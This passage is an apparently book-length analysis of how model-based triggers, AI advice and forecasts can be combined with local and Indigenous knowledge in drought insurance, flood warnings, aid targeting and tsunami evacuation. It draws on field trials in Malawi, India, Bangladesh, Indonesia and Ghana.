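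The government did not renew the policy for the next season, but it later bought drought insurance through the same group. That insurance paid $11.2 million in August 2024 after another severe drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

### Building local knowledge into the rule

In Malawi, a survey of seed sellers and farmers would probably have caught the error at little cost. It would not have slowed the payment, since the answers would have been in the model before the drought began. The survey has to be repeated before each season because farmers change crops. It also has to reach people who know the answers, and the villagers Reeves interviewed had never heard of the policy.

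Residents can help set thresholds too. The Bangladesh payments all depended on one gauge, but the flood peaked between mid-July and early August, depending on the village. People in each area could tell planners the gauge level at which their fields or roads usually flood. Planners could check those answers against past floods and set a separate trigger for each area. These triggers would still not account for a change that nobody had noticed when the parties agreed the rule, such as a new breach in an embankment.

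A local observation can cover that gap as a second trigger, but the result depends on whether the rule requires one trigger or both. Suppose a model and a village survey each catch 80% of droughts and each give a false alarm in 10% of other years, with unrelated errors. If either can release money, together they catch 96% of droughts but give false alarms in 19% of other years. If the rule requires both, false alarms fall to 1% of other years, but the rule catches only 64% of droughts.

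For small cash payments to very poor people, it is usually better to let either trigger start the payment, because money sent after a false alarm still buys food for someone who needs it. Malawi's policy could have paid if either the model's estimate or the national committee's showed enough people in need. The committee reported in May 2016, the month Malawi had expected its money. The government took part in that assessment and would also have received the payout, so it would have had a reason to overcount. The UN agencies' involvement offered some protection against this, and an independent sample of villages could offer more.

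Some evidence suggests that local observers can do this job. Pople and colleagues compared their satellite estimates of flooding with informants' accounts in 20 areas of Bangladesh, and the two agreed in most cases. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response* also supports adding help soon after a disaster where a forecast gives only a few days' notice. A payment based on observed damage arrives too late to help people move livestock, but it can arrive months before conventional aid.

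Reeves recommends a reserve fund for cases in which the model clearly misses a disaster. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the gap between what an index pays and what people lose. A reserve can cover errors that nobody foresaw, including errors in the second trigger, but it needs funding, and someone has to decide what counts as a clear miss. Insurers prefer a fixed index partly because the insured party can't influence it. Reeves thinks this concern doesn't apply to a scheme meant to help poor people, but a government can exaggerate its losses under that kind of scheme too.

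The reserve therefore needs its own rules on who can ask for a review, what evidence counts and how soon reviewers must answer. An earthquake alert leaves no time for a review, and a flood forecast leaves very little. A drought develops over a season, so Malawi and its insurer could have spent a month checking what farmers had planted and still paid before food distribution was due to start in August.

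## Experiments with automated advice, alerts and aid

Even when drought payments start automatically, people still have to notice if the model assumes the wrong crop. Past disasters are a poor guide to whether they will, because nobody knows what the same officials would have done with different advice. Experiments can test this by giving similar people different advice, alerts or aid and comparing the results. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from outside disaster work. The field trials took place in villages where floods and rain matter a great deal, but they tested households rather than the officials who order evacuations.

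### Wrong advice and too little time

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people made predictions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants disagreed with the system's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to answer, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

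The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. An officer who sees "no flood" on her screen before she hears from people at the riverbank may do the same. But the research was about AI advice in general, so the percentages may not apply to her.

These figures also cover only wrong advice. Suppose the AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100. The extra 15 seconds would help people avoid about four of its 20 errors. If the extra time also made them reject another 5% of the 80 correct predictions, those four new mistakes would cancel the gain. Experiments on human oversight have to count both accepted errors and rejected correct predictions, since an officer who questions every forecast will catch all the wrong ones and may still do worse than the model.

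Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI system's confidence is low and less when it is high. Combined with explanations of the advice, this reduced anchoring and made the final decisions more accurate. A flood officer could similarly spend most of her time on evenings when the ensemble's runs disagree. But the method relies on confidence being low when the system is likely to be wrong. If the runs agree only because they share a mistake, the officer would have the least time to catch it.

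Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 studies of people and AI in disasters, but many of the results they describe concern only the AI system. One model sorted disaster videos with up to 73% accuracy, and DisasterResponseGPT drafts response plans within seconds for people to check. Neither finding shows that an emergency manager makes better decisions with the system than without it. Domfeh and Dancy set out to exclude purely theoretical work, but they included a framework for combining AI with expert judgement that they call mainly conceptual.

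### When a person and an AI system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people without AI, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

A person can improve on an AI system's answers only if she can tell which ones are likely to be wrong, and the same is true of an official who overrules a forecast. People working with an AI system tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the system, and to lose accuracy when the system was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at spotting bad advice about it. The combinations also did better at creating content than at choosing between options, which is what officials do when they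 decide whether to order an evacuation.

The relevant comparison depends on what the town is allowed to do. If the law requires an official to decide, the town should compare her decisions with and without the software's advice, and the average result supports giving her the advice. If the town could let the software sound the siren unsupervised, it should compare the official and software together with the software alone. In that case, the average result supports letting whichever of the two performs better act alone.

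Blattberg and Hoch found that using a formula to combine a model's forecast with a manager's always beat using either alone. The meta-analysis seems to contradict this, but in a typical experiment on AI advice, a person sees the advice and decides how much of it to use, so they can anchor on it or stubbornly resist it. A town could avoid some of this by having the officer write down her own estimate before she opens the forecast. It could also use these estimates to test whether her judgement adds anything.

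### Flood alerts carried by village volunteers

Google sends flood alerts to Android phones in Bihar, a state in northern India, but many people there never received them. Only about one in five respondents to a 2019 survey of 81 flood-hit villages used a smartphone, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies.

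In *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, the economists Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a trial of using volunteers to spread Google's flood alerts. It covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. A computer picked 160 of them to have volunteers, who pass on the alerts by loudspeaker, telephone, text message and home visits. The other 159 have none. Android users in both groups still receive the alerts directly, so the trial can measure what the volunteers add to the forecast, but not the value of the forecast itself.

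IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results for two flood seasons. IDinsight, a research organisation, collected the data for the second. Compared with households in the other panchayats, those with volunteers reported:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| Increase in the number of alerts | 294% | 503% |
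| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water arrived | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The first two rows imply that the average household without volunteers received fewer than one alert a season. In 2022 the volunteers roughly quadrupled the number of alerts but raised the share of households that received any by only a quarter, so most of the extra alerts probably went to households that would have received at least one anyway. By 2023 the volunteers were reaching many more households that would otherwise have received none.

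People also acted on the alerts. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. It gives no matching figure for riverside families, who may have gained less because they can watch the water themselves. Jogender Yadav, a villager who received no warning in 2022, told the researchers, "The river herself tells us when she is coming." He also said that nearby villages never used to flood. Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* argues that community knowledge becomes less reliable as floods reach new places and come at unfamiliar times. The inland result fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

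The 2023 survey of 5,582 households found that those in the volunteer panchayats spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, which IDinsight reports as a 35.5% fall, and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, an 8.9% fall. Both percentages imply a baseline of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending rather than of spending on illness and injury separately. Among households with the worst flooding, those in volunteer panchayats scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, a small difference. They were also less likely to draw on savings, mortgage property, take out new loans or cut back on essentials.

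The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households between $12 and $36 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding. The published summary gives no margins of error for any of these results. Surveyors reached only about 79% of the people in the sample, and families who had moved away after a bad flood may have been the hardest to find. According to the summary, the households that received the most alerts also prepared better and were healthier. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between panchayats, because the number of alerts each household received was not randomly assigned, and cautious families may have sought them out. The trial's registration, last updated in September 2025, still listed it as ongoing.

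The volunteers in the trial supplied trust and a loud voice, but correcting the forecast wasn't part of their role. Mahendra Bikram Karki, a volunteer on the Ratu, a small river that flows from Nepal into Bihar, does check for errors. He watches a sensor under a bridge upstream, and his phone alerts him when the water passes the warning level. According to Dialogue Earth's *Community cooperation across Nepal India border saves lives during floods*, he calls volunteers across the border and then goes to check the sensor, since a blockage can cause a false reading. Because he calls first, the check doesn't delay the warning to villages downstream. The article is journalism, so it can't show how often the check catches an error.

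### Farmers who expected different monsoons

An alert can change what people do only if it differs from what they already expect. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) tested this with farmers in Telangana, in southern India. An early monsoon there means a longer growing season, but farmers must choose their crops and rent land before they know when the rain will start.

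The researchers selected about five farmers in each of 250 villages and asked them when they thought the monsoon would begin. They then gave a forecast to farmers in 100 villages, offered insurance in 50, and gave nothing to farmers in the other 100. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports the forecast that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause for about ten days, and become continuous after 29 June. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany roughly 40 days ahead. The institute's method had predicted the start to within a week in each of the ten years before the trial, but in tests over 50 past years it was right only about 73% of the time.

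Farmers' guesses about when the monsoon would arrive differed by as much as four weeks, but their average was close to the actual date. It was an ordinary year, so farmers could have guessed well just by remembering when the monsoon normally comes, without reading any signs. Only an unusual year could show whether they can predict the monsoon's arrival.

Farmers who received the forecast held beliefs that were 26% closer to the true date than those of farmers who didn't, so most of the error remained. They may have relied too little on a good forecast, or they may have been sensibly cautious about an unfamiliar one with a long-run accuracy of 73%. The trial can't show which.

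The farmers' responses depended on what they had expected:

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast implied | Change in land farmed |
|---|---|---:|
| An early monsoon | A worse season than expected | −22% |
| About the forecast date | No change | None |
| A late monsoon | A better season than expected | +21% |

The late group also became 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. The two groups' changes in land nearly cancelled out on average, so the forecast would have looked useless if the researchers had reported only that average. A trial of flood warnings could miss an effect in the same way if it pooled all residents, because a good forecast should calm those who are anxious and alarm those who are complacent.

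The benefits were modest. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and a broad index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Burlig and colleagues point out that this is more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, and that a forecast costs very little to send. Severe flooding in July made the effect on farm income harder to measure. Among farmers the flood spared, very uncertain estimates suggest that those who had planted more earned about $493 more than similar farmers without the forecast, while those who had planted less earned about $341 less.

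The loss in the second group suggests that an accurate forecast may not help everyone. These farmers cut back after learning that the season would be worse than they had thought, but similar farmers who didn't get the forecast planted more and seem to have earned more from farming. Burlig and colleagues expect people to make up for this by putting their money and time into other work. The farmers who cut back earned about $80 more from other businesses, but that estimate is also uncertain, and only 14% of the sample owned such a business. The evidence of a benefit is therefore stronger for the farmers as a whole than for those who cut back.

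A much larger project followed in 2025, when a government-led effort sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's start to 38 million Indian farmers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. A farmer's memory of normal dates would help least in such a year. The number of recipients doesn't show how many farmers changed their plans or whether doing so helped them.

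### Phone records, surveys and community rankings

Aid agencies also choose between algorithms and local knowledge when they decide who should receive money. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households there and wanted to reach the poorest 21%.

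A proxy means test is a household survey that estimates a family's spending from things an interviewer can check, such as the number of rooms, the roof and whether there is a fridge. The phone method makes the same estimate from 1,578 statistics on a household's calls, texts, data use and movements between phone masts. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents of a neighbourhood met and ranked its households by social and economic status.

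To test the methods, the researchers needed to know who was really poor. They asked 5,006 households in detail about their spending and treated the answers as the truth. They trained the survey and phone methods on three-quarters of these households and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. The results for a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households were:

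| Method | Chosen households that were among the poorest 21% | Extra cost per household screened | Benefit, as a share of perfect selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Household survey | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | almost nothing | 45.1% |
| Community ranking | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Random choice | 21% | – | 32.6% |

In the last column, a dollar counts for much more if it goes to a poorer family, and the cost of screening is taken into account. The household survey was the most accurate method and had the greatest overall benefit. It would have cost $177,900, including the detailed spending survey needed to set it up, compared with $46,600 for the phone method. Each chosen family would have received $229 with the household survey instead of $236, but the better selection easily made up for the $7 difference. The community ranking did worst of the three and was also the most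 expensive per household.

The phone method is the better choice when money is short. In Bangladesh, it would have done more good than the survey if the programme had less than $4 to spend per household screened. If each interview cost $4, the median in earlier research, that threshold would rise to $15. In data from a programme in Togo with about $24 per household screened, the phone method did slightly better, achieving 68.1% of the possible benefit against the survey's 65.7%. But the Togo test left out families whose phones the researchers couldn't match to the records, which favours the phone method. Under both the Bangladesh and Togo figures, 66 of 95 countries' cash-aid budgets were large enough to favour the survey, and ten were small enough to favour the phone method.

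### Why the neighbours did badly

The community ranking may have failed partly because the researchers scored it on household spending, while the residents were looking for low social and economic status. Residents were more likely than the survey or the phone method to choose widows and widowers. They may have known about hardships that a spending survey misses, or may have thought that a widow deserved help even if she was not among the poorest. Still, when Aiken and colleagues compared the rankings with people's own sense of how poor they were, the community did only about as well as the phone records. It also came last at finding the poorest families within each neighbourhood, where residents should have had an advantage.

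Some knowledge also seems to have been lost in the meetings. The researchers asked households in private to rate eight others nearby. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.15 between the meetings' rankings and actual spending. It was 0.32 for the private ratings, but these included people's ratings of themselves, which they could easily distort if money depended on them. For neighbours' ratings alone it was 0.23, the same as for the phone method, and it rose to 0.32 when the researchers kept only ratings from neighbours who were confident in their knowledge. An agency that wants local knowledge may do better to ask several people privately, and to ask how well each one knows the family, than to call a meeting.

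Combining the methods mostly didn't help. Replacing some of the survey's choices with the community's made the selection no more accurate. An algorithm given data from several methods generally did no better than the best single source. Adding the private ratings to the phone method improved it by only a few percentage points. Knowledge about widows could still be valuable to an agency that wants to help them, since a test based on spending doesn't measure that value.

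Residents preferred the community method. In a later survey of 1,100 households that had seen both methods, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community's selection fair than the phone method's. The comparison is poor, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge, because the phone programme paid $300 and the community programme $9, people had heard almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and the community payments were more recent. Earlier randomised comparisons of community selection with household surveys also disagree. People in Indonesia preferred community selection, while people in Niger were more likely to see the survey as legitimate.

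Interviewing households is the most accurate method, but it might be too slow after a flood. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 households would take 25,000 hours, or about a month for 100 interviewers working eight hours a day. An agency could do the interviews before the flood season, but Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that such surveys lose about nine percentage points of accuracy a year. Phone records are quicker to process once the agency has trained the model and has permission to use them. But they show who was poor before the flood, and a family that lost its house last night may have looked comfortable in last month's records. A neighbour can report that loss straight away, but the trial didn't test how well neighbours do so.

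### From these trials to an evacuation

The laboratory results are more useful for showing what mistakes people make with advice than for predicting how often officials will make them. An emergency manager has training and may know the area. She also has to answer for the result, which could make her check the model more carefully or follow it to avoid blame. The 48% and 67% figures from the timing experiment don't show which effect is stronger.

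The monsoon trial involved real decisions about people's livelihoods, but farmers had more than a month to think and could match their response to how convinced they were, for example by planting a little less. A family must either leave its house or stay, so a warning that moves its beliefs a quarter of the way towards the truth may not change what it does. But if the family was already close to leaving, a small change in belief could be enough to make it go.

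The results on aid transfer least well to disaster response. Ranking households in a neighbourhood by spending is hard, so residents' poor performance is weak evidence about whether they know who uses a wheelchair or has no car. Mistakes are also more serious in a rescue. A method that finds half of the poorest families is a good way to share out limited cash, but a rescue list that missed half of the people who can't walk would be catastrophic.

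The Bihar trial is the closest to an evacuation, because it used real flood alerts and households had to act before the water came. Its design also avoids an ethical problem, since nobody lost access to a warning because of the experiment. A further trial could keep the volunteers everywhere and randomly choose which of them may also send reports to the forecasters. Comparing misses and false alarms in the two groups would show whether local observations improve the forecast as well as its delivery.

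Researchers could test officials in exercises like those agencies already hold for drone damage maps. Each official would record a decision before seeing the model's advice and another afterwards. The advice would be wrong in some cases, and some officials would receive a report from the ground that contradicted the advice. The researchers could then count how often officials followed bad advice or rejected good advice, and check whether the report helped them tell the two apart.

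## Studies of local and Indigenous knowledge of hazards

An officer weighing a resident's report against a forecast needs to know roughly how often such reports are right. Researchers have collected a lot of local and Indigenous knowledge about weather and hazards but have seldom tested its accuracy. In *The performance of Climate Information Service in delivering scientific, local, and hybrid weather forecasts*, Sutanto, Paparrizos and colleagues (2024) cite a count of more than 1,350 natural signs that farmers use to predict the weather, 948 of them in Africa. They knew of only two earlier studies that had measured how accurate farmers' forecasts were.

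### What each method can establish

Interviews show what people believe and say they do, but not whether their beliefs are correct. Rice farmers in northern Ghana named earthworms, clouds, ducks, caterpillars and butterflies as their most reliable signs of rain, but when researchers checked the signs against rain gauges, only caterpillars and butterflies were among the five best. People can also underrate their own knowledge. Farmers in Bangladesh thought scientific forecasts were better than local ones, but Sutanto and colleagues found that the local forecasts scored slightly better against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Both types of forecast scored almost 50% worse against gauges on the ground, so the scores here also depend on the reference data.

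Oral history can preserve accounts of events that happened before there were instruments to record them, including how people survived. It is less reliable on the dates and sizes of events, and families who tell the same story may all have it from one ancestor. Written records or a layer of sand left by a wave can provide a separate check.

Residents make participatory maps by marking features such as past flood levels, safe paths and blocked drains. Visitors can check many of these on site, but what a map shows depends on who came to the mapping meeting, and maps go out of date.

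A prediction diary is the only one of these methods that measures both misses and false alarms. Forecasters write down each prediction before the event, and someone records what happens. This works for daily rain, because one farmer can make 200 forecasts in a season. Tsunamis are too rare for this method, so the evidence on them comes from single disasters.

### The smong tradition on Simeulue

Simeulue is an Indonesian island off the coast of Aceh, a province at the northern end of Sumatra. A tsunami devastated it in 1907 and, according to local legend, killed up to 70% of the population. Islanders call a tsunami *smong* and have passed the story on through songs, poems and bedtime tales. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) describes the rule that people learned from the story, which is to run to the hills after strong shaking that lasts about a minute.

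The earthquake of 26 December 2004 began about 40 km from the northern tip of Indonesia's Simeulue Island. In Langi, a village of about 800 people on that coast, the sea arrived eight minutes after the shaking stopped. The wave was 10 to 15 metres high and left only concrete foundations, but nobody in the village died.

Local officials counted seven tsunami deaths among the island's 78,128 people. The UN counted 35 deaths from the earthquake and tsunami together, but 22 of those were in the district around the capital, which the wave did not flood. Even if the tsunami had caused all 35 deaths, it would have killed fewer than one in 2,000 islanders. At Jantang, on the Aceh mainland, the first wave came 20 minutes after the shaking, and by some reports well over half of about 10,000 people died.

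No tsunami warning system covered the Indian Ocean at the time. McAdoo and colleagues estimate that one would have needed at least ten minutes to analyse the data, which was too long for Langi. People in Sri Lanka and East Africa felt no shaking, so the rule would not have helped them, but the wave took hours to arrive and an official warning could have saved many lives.

### Hills, lower waves and gunfire

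Simeulue's geography also helped. Taipei Times (2005) reported that the island's hills are close to the shore, while people on broader coastal plains had few places to run. Waves in the more populous south averaged only about three metres, but they destroyed up to 70% of the buildings in some places, so people who had stayed at home would have been in serious danger.

Langi is better evidence for the tradition than the island's total, because it had the highest waves and the least time to escape. High ground just behind the village explains how people could escape, but not why all of them left within eight minutes.

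On the mainland, a war between the army and separatist rebels made the signs harder to read. Many people in Jantang mistook bangs from the direction of the sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did during fighting. Even someone who recognised the danger might have hesitated to run into hills where rebels hid.

McAdoo and colleagues interviewed only four survivors in Jantang, a town of 10,000, and none of them had connected an earthquake with a tsunami. Interviewing survivors should, if anything, overstate how many people knew of the link, since those who knew were more likely to escape. But four interviews are too few to show what the whole town knew.

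Practice probably mattered as well. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2024), the villagers evacuate after every long earthquake, about once every two to three years, and a large tsunami almost never follows. At that rate they would have fled 30 to 50 times between 1907 and 2004. Langi's residents told a visitor that they treated each evacuation as practice. False alarms apparently did not reduce their trust, perhaps because leaving required only a walk uphill and a few days away from home.

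Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* explains that the story merges two earthquakes into one, which makes no difference to the advice. A variation in the rule itself could be more serious, because in the Observatory's version people run when they feel violent shaking and also see the sea draw back. Anyone in Langi who waited to watch the water would have lost part of the eight minutes, and some tsunamis arrive without the sea drawing back first. The sign can also mislead people into staying away. Another earthquake in March 2005 lifted parts of the island, so the sea seemed to have withdrawn for a long time, and people stayed in the hills for fear that it would return.

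### Twelve farmers and 214 days of forecasts

Nyadzi, Werners and colleagues (2021), in *Techniques and skills of indigenous weather and seasonal climate forecast*, used prediction diaries to test Indigenous rainfall forecasts in Kumbungu, a district of northern Ghana. Twelve farmers, each from a different community, kept the diaries from April to October 2017. Every morning at six, each farmer used a phone app with pictures instead of text to record whether he expected rain in the next 24 hours, how heavy it would be, which signs he had seen and how sure he was. He also measured the rain with a gauge. The signs included loud frogs, ants carrying their eggs uphill, a ring around the moon and painful mosquito bites during the day.

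On average, the 12 farmers predicted 30% of the rain events and the Ghana Meteorological Agency predicted 34%. Nyadzi's thesis, *Best of Both Worlds*, reports that the farmers' results ranged from 16% in one village to 61% in another. Three of them did better than the agency in their own communities.

These hit rates leave out false alarms, which the thesis reports for days when the farmer and the agency agreed. Averaged over the communities, both predicted rain on 18 days, and it rained on three of them (17%). Both predicted a dry day 112 times, and it rained on 12 of those days (11%). A shared forecast of rain was therefore only a weak sign of rain.

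Farmers correctly predicted only 6% of heavy rainfalls, the events that matter most for flood warnings, and eight of the 12 predicted none. Farmers' confidence was not consistently related to their accuracy, so an officer taking calls during a storm should be careful about giving more weight to a caller who sounds certain.

Farmers relied most often on hot weather (138 times) and clouds (118 times). These signs may add little to a weather model, which already includes temperature and moisture. Butterflies were the most accurate sign, at 45.5%, but also the rarest, and that percentage could come from as few as five correct predictions out of 11.

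The farmers predicted the end of the rainy season better than the agency did. They had no clear signs for it and relied on experience, but 42% got it right for their own village, while the agency got it right for none of the 12 villages.

Rainfall over the seven months ranged from 492 mm in one village to 1,563 mm in another. Some of the difference may come from the gauges, which the researchers made from plastic water bottles. But farmers also said that rain they had confidently expected sometimes fell on the next village instead, and the agency had only one station for the area. People in places like Kumbungu may be able to contribute more by measuring rainfall than by predicting it.

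### Combining the farmers with the weather agency

Nyadzi, Werners and colleagues (2022), in *Towards weather and climate services that integrate indigenous and scientific forecasts*, turned the two sources into one probability. They treated the share of farmers who predicted an outcome as its probability, then averaged it with the agency's figure, using the hit rates of 0.30 and 0.34 as weights. For near-normal rainfall in the 2017 season, 58% of the farmers and a 35% chance from the agency gave

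(0.30 × 58 + 0.34 × 35) / (0.30 + 0.34) = 45.8%.

The same calculation for all three outcomes gives:

| Forecast for the 2017 season | Above normal | Near normal | Below normal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Farmers | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| Weather agency | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Combined | 36.7% | 45.8% | 17.5% |

Rainfall was near normal, the outcome favoured by the combined forecast but not by the agency's. The combined forecast also favoured the right outcome in 2018. But the farmers' own forecast did so in both years, with more confidence, and two seasons are too few to rank the methods.

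Daily forecasts work the same way. If nine of the 12 farmers expect rain and the agency gives a 40% chance, the combined probability is 56%. Averaged over the five months from June to October 2017, the results were:

| Forecast | Rain followed when the stated chance was above 50% | Rain followed when it was 50% or less |
|---|---:|---:|
| Farmers | 44.6% | 35.8% |
| Weather agency | 38.0% | 27.0% |
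| Combined | 58.8% | 30.8% |

The combined forecast separated wet days from dry ones much better than either source alone. This comparison uses averages that give every month equal weight, even months with very few forecasts above 50%. The farmers' figure for such forecasts was 100% in August and 0% in September and October, which suggests that some months had only a handful. The combination did best in two of the five months, and in June it did slightly worse than either source.

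The formula also has weaknesses as a general method. Its weights come from hit rates, which ignore false alarms, and the weights are so similar that the result is nearly a plain average. The formula also treats the share of farmers who expect rain as the probability of rain, which assumes that rain follows about 75% of the time when nine of 12 farmers expect it. The table makes this doubtful, since rain followed less than half the time when most of the farmers predicted it. The farmers' predictions are also not independent evidence when they are all based on the same sign, such as a hot night.

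A simpler method predicts rain whenever either the local or the scientific forecast does. Paparrizos, Vignola and Sutanto (2024) tested it in *Integrating user- and data-driven weather forecasts to develop legitimate, credible, and salient information services*. They used the Hanssen-Kuipers score, which is the share of rainy days with a rain forecast minus the share of dry days with one. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a useless one 0. In Bangladesh the combination scored 0.39, against 0.36 for each source alone. In Ghana it scored 0.54, between the local forecast's 0.46 and the scientific forecast's 0.59. There it caught more of the rain but gave too many false alarms, as usually happens when either source can raise an alert.

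Machine learning may find a better rule for combining local and scientific forecasts. In *Next-generation hybrid precipitation forecasts that integrate Indigenous knowledge*, Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues (2025) combined the two in northern Ghana using random forests, programs that pool the votes of many simple decision trees. In *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts* (2026), Sutanto and colleagues report a Hanssen-Kuipers score of 0.79 for the combination, against 0.50 for the scientific forecast and 0.37 for the local one. The gain is large, but it is based on data from four rain gauges, and random forests can fit the peculiarities of a small data set. Testing the combination in new villages over another season would show how much of the gain remains.

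### When experience misleads

Before Typhoon Haiyan reached the Philippine city of Tacloban in November 2013, the national weather agency warned of a storm surge up to seven metres high. Many residents underestimated the danger because the typhoons they had lived through had brought wind and rain but had not sent the sea through their homes. Some did not know what "storm surge" meant, and survivors said afterwards that they would have run if officials had called it a tsunami.

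A typhoon in 1897 had also driven a deadly surge onto the coast at Tacloban. The tsunami that people on Simeulue remember came only ten years later, so the age of the event can't explain why the islanders remembered the lesson and people in Tacloban largely forgot it. Simeulue's rule didn't require anyone to estimate the size of the wave, and frequent earthquakes gave people practice in leaving. Frequent typhoons may have had the opposite effect in Tacloban, where each storm people survived at home made staying seem safer.

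Newcomers may know nothing about a place's past disasters. Parents on Simeulue tell the smong stories to their children, so someone who moves there as an adult could miss them. A family that buys a house by a river in a dry decade may never hear where the last flood reached. When the sea drew back before the 2004 tsunami, many people on other coasts watched from the beach or collected stranded fish, according to the Taipei Times. Schools and employers can teach newcomers a simple rule, as some Japanese schools do for tsunamis, but detailed knowledge of a river takes longer to learn.

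Climate change may make some signs less reliable. Paparrizos and colleagues point out that many animals are migrating differently and many plants are flowering earlier or later, often without farmers noticing. In Kumbungu, farmers said butterflies were becoming rare. After drought affected 60% of the cultivated land in northern and central Ghana in 2024, Edward Karaweh, a former leader of the agricultural workers' union, called traditional forecasting unsustainable, according to Ghana News Agency's *When the Rains ‘Lied’* (2025).

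His concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured the decline. Researchers can test a computer model on the weather of 1990, but they can't recover what a farmer would have predicted that year. Without diaries kept over many years, they can't tell whether the signs have become less reliable or were never as reliable as people remember.

### Who counts as an expert, and who owns the records

All 12 forecasters in Kumbungu were men over 45. Communities helped choose them as their most trusted forecasters, and the researchers wanted people with at least 30 years of farming experience. The researchers also asked candidates how many rains out of ten they could predict, and took those who gave the highest numbers. This was a doubtful test, since the farmers' confidence later proved unrelated to their accuracy. A few weeks of trial forecasts would have been a better test.

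The researchers left out the *sabanda*, or "bearers of rain knowledge", whom their neighbours consider exceptionally accurate, especially about the season ahead. The sabanda predict by what people believe is a divine gift rather than by natural signs, and the researchers did not regard this as rational. Predictions can be scored using a diary whatever their origin, so including the sabanda would have shown whether they deserved their reputation.

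Women were missing from the group too. *Forecast probability, lead time and farmer decision-making in rice farming systems* (Nyamekye, Nyadzi and colleagues, 2020) cites research from another part of northern Ghana, where illiteracy and limited access to phones made it harder for women to get climate information. The Kumbungu project supplied phones and an app that needed no reading, so it could have included women who faced those barriers. Leaving women out of flood mapping could be harmful, because a group of male farmers may mark every field but forget the path to the clinic. Asking people separately can also bring out knowledge that would be lost in a meeting, as it did in the aid rankings in Bangladesh.

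None of the 108 farmers whom Nyadzi and colleagues interviewed wanted researchers to collect their knowledge once, build a model and leave. They thought this would make the forecasts worse, because conditions in their villages keep changing. Most (75%) preferred the weighted average, to which forecasters continually send new predictions. The other 25% preferred regular meetings at which farmers and scientists agree on a forecast. Forecasters in four districts of Tanzania met among themselves every two weeks during the 2025 rainy season, and later compared their predictions with the weather agency's at a workshop, according to CAN Tanzania (2025).

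Ownership is a separate problem. Sutanto and Bosdijk (2024) published the data and code behind the machine-learning forecast in *Data and script used in the paper*, so others can check the work. Once such records are public, though, the people who supplied them can't control who reuses them or share in any profit. A community may also regard some knowledge as sacred, or not want strangers to know where its frail residents live. Before collecting anything, researchers and agencies can settle these matters, including who may see the raw records, whether people can withdraw them and how the results will come back to the village. The forecast would also have to be good, since all but two of the 108 farmers said they would use a combined one only if it proved reliable.

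### Taking reports during a flood

An emergency office has no time to run a diary study during a flood, but it can prepare a short form beforehand and train people to use it. The call taker should write down what the caller saw before asking what it means. A second person can check a report that "water is over the kerb at the school and has risen by one brick in ten minutes", but not a report that "the river is going to burst". The form should also record the exact place, the time of the observation and whether the caller saw it or heard about it from someone else.

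The next step is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the first caller, such as a camera, a gauge upstream or a resident on the other bank. How long to spend on this depends on the action. A crew can go to a blocked culvert after one call, since the visit will check the report. Evacuating a care home justifies a few more minutes of checking, unless the only road out is about to flood.

Every report should have an expiry time, because a road that was clear at eight may be under water by nine, and an old "all clear" can be more dangerous than no report. Watchers should also call at fixed times when they have seen nothing unusual. Otherwise, when no call comes, the officer can't tell whether the river is quiet or the phone isn't working.

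The Kumbungu app is useful for this work because it uses pictures, records the time and place, and stores entries until the phone has a signal. To encourage farmers to continue using it, the researchers set daily alarms and promised them that they could keep the phones. A town could have its watchers send a weekly report in the wet season so that they don't have to learn the system during an emergency.

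Afterwards, someone has to record what happened at each place, including places where a caller expected a flood and none came. Over several years, these records would show how often the town's watchers call on evenings without a flood.

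## What inquiries found after four disasters

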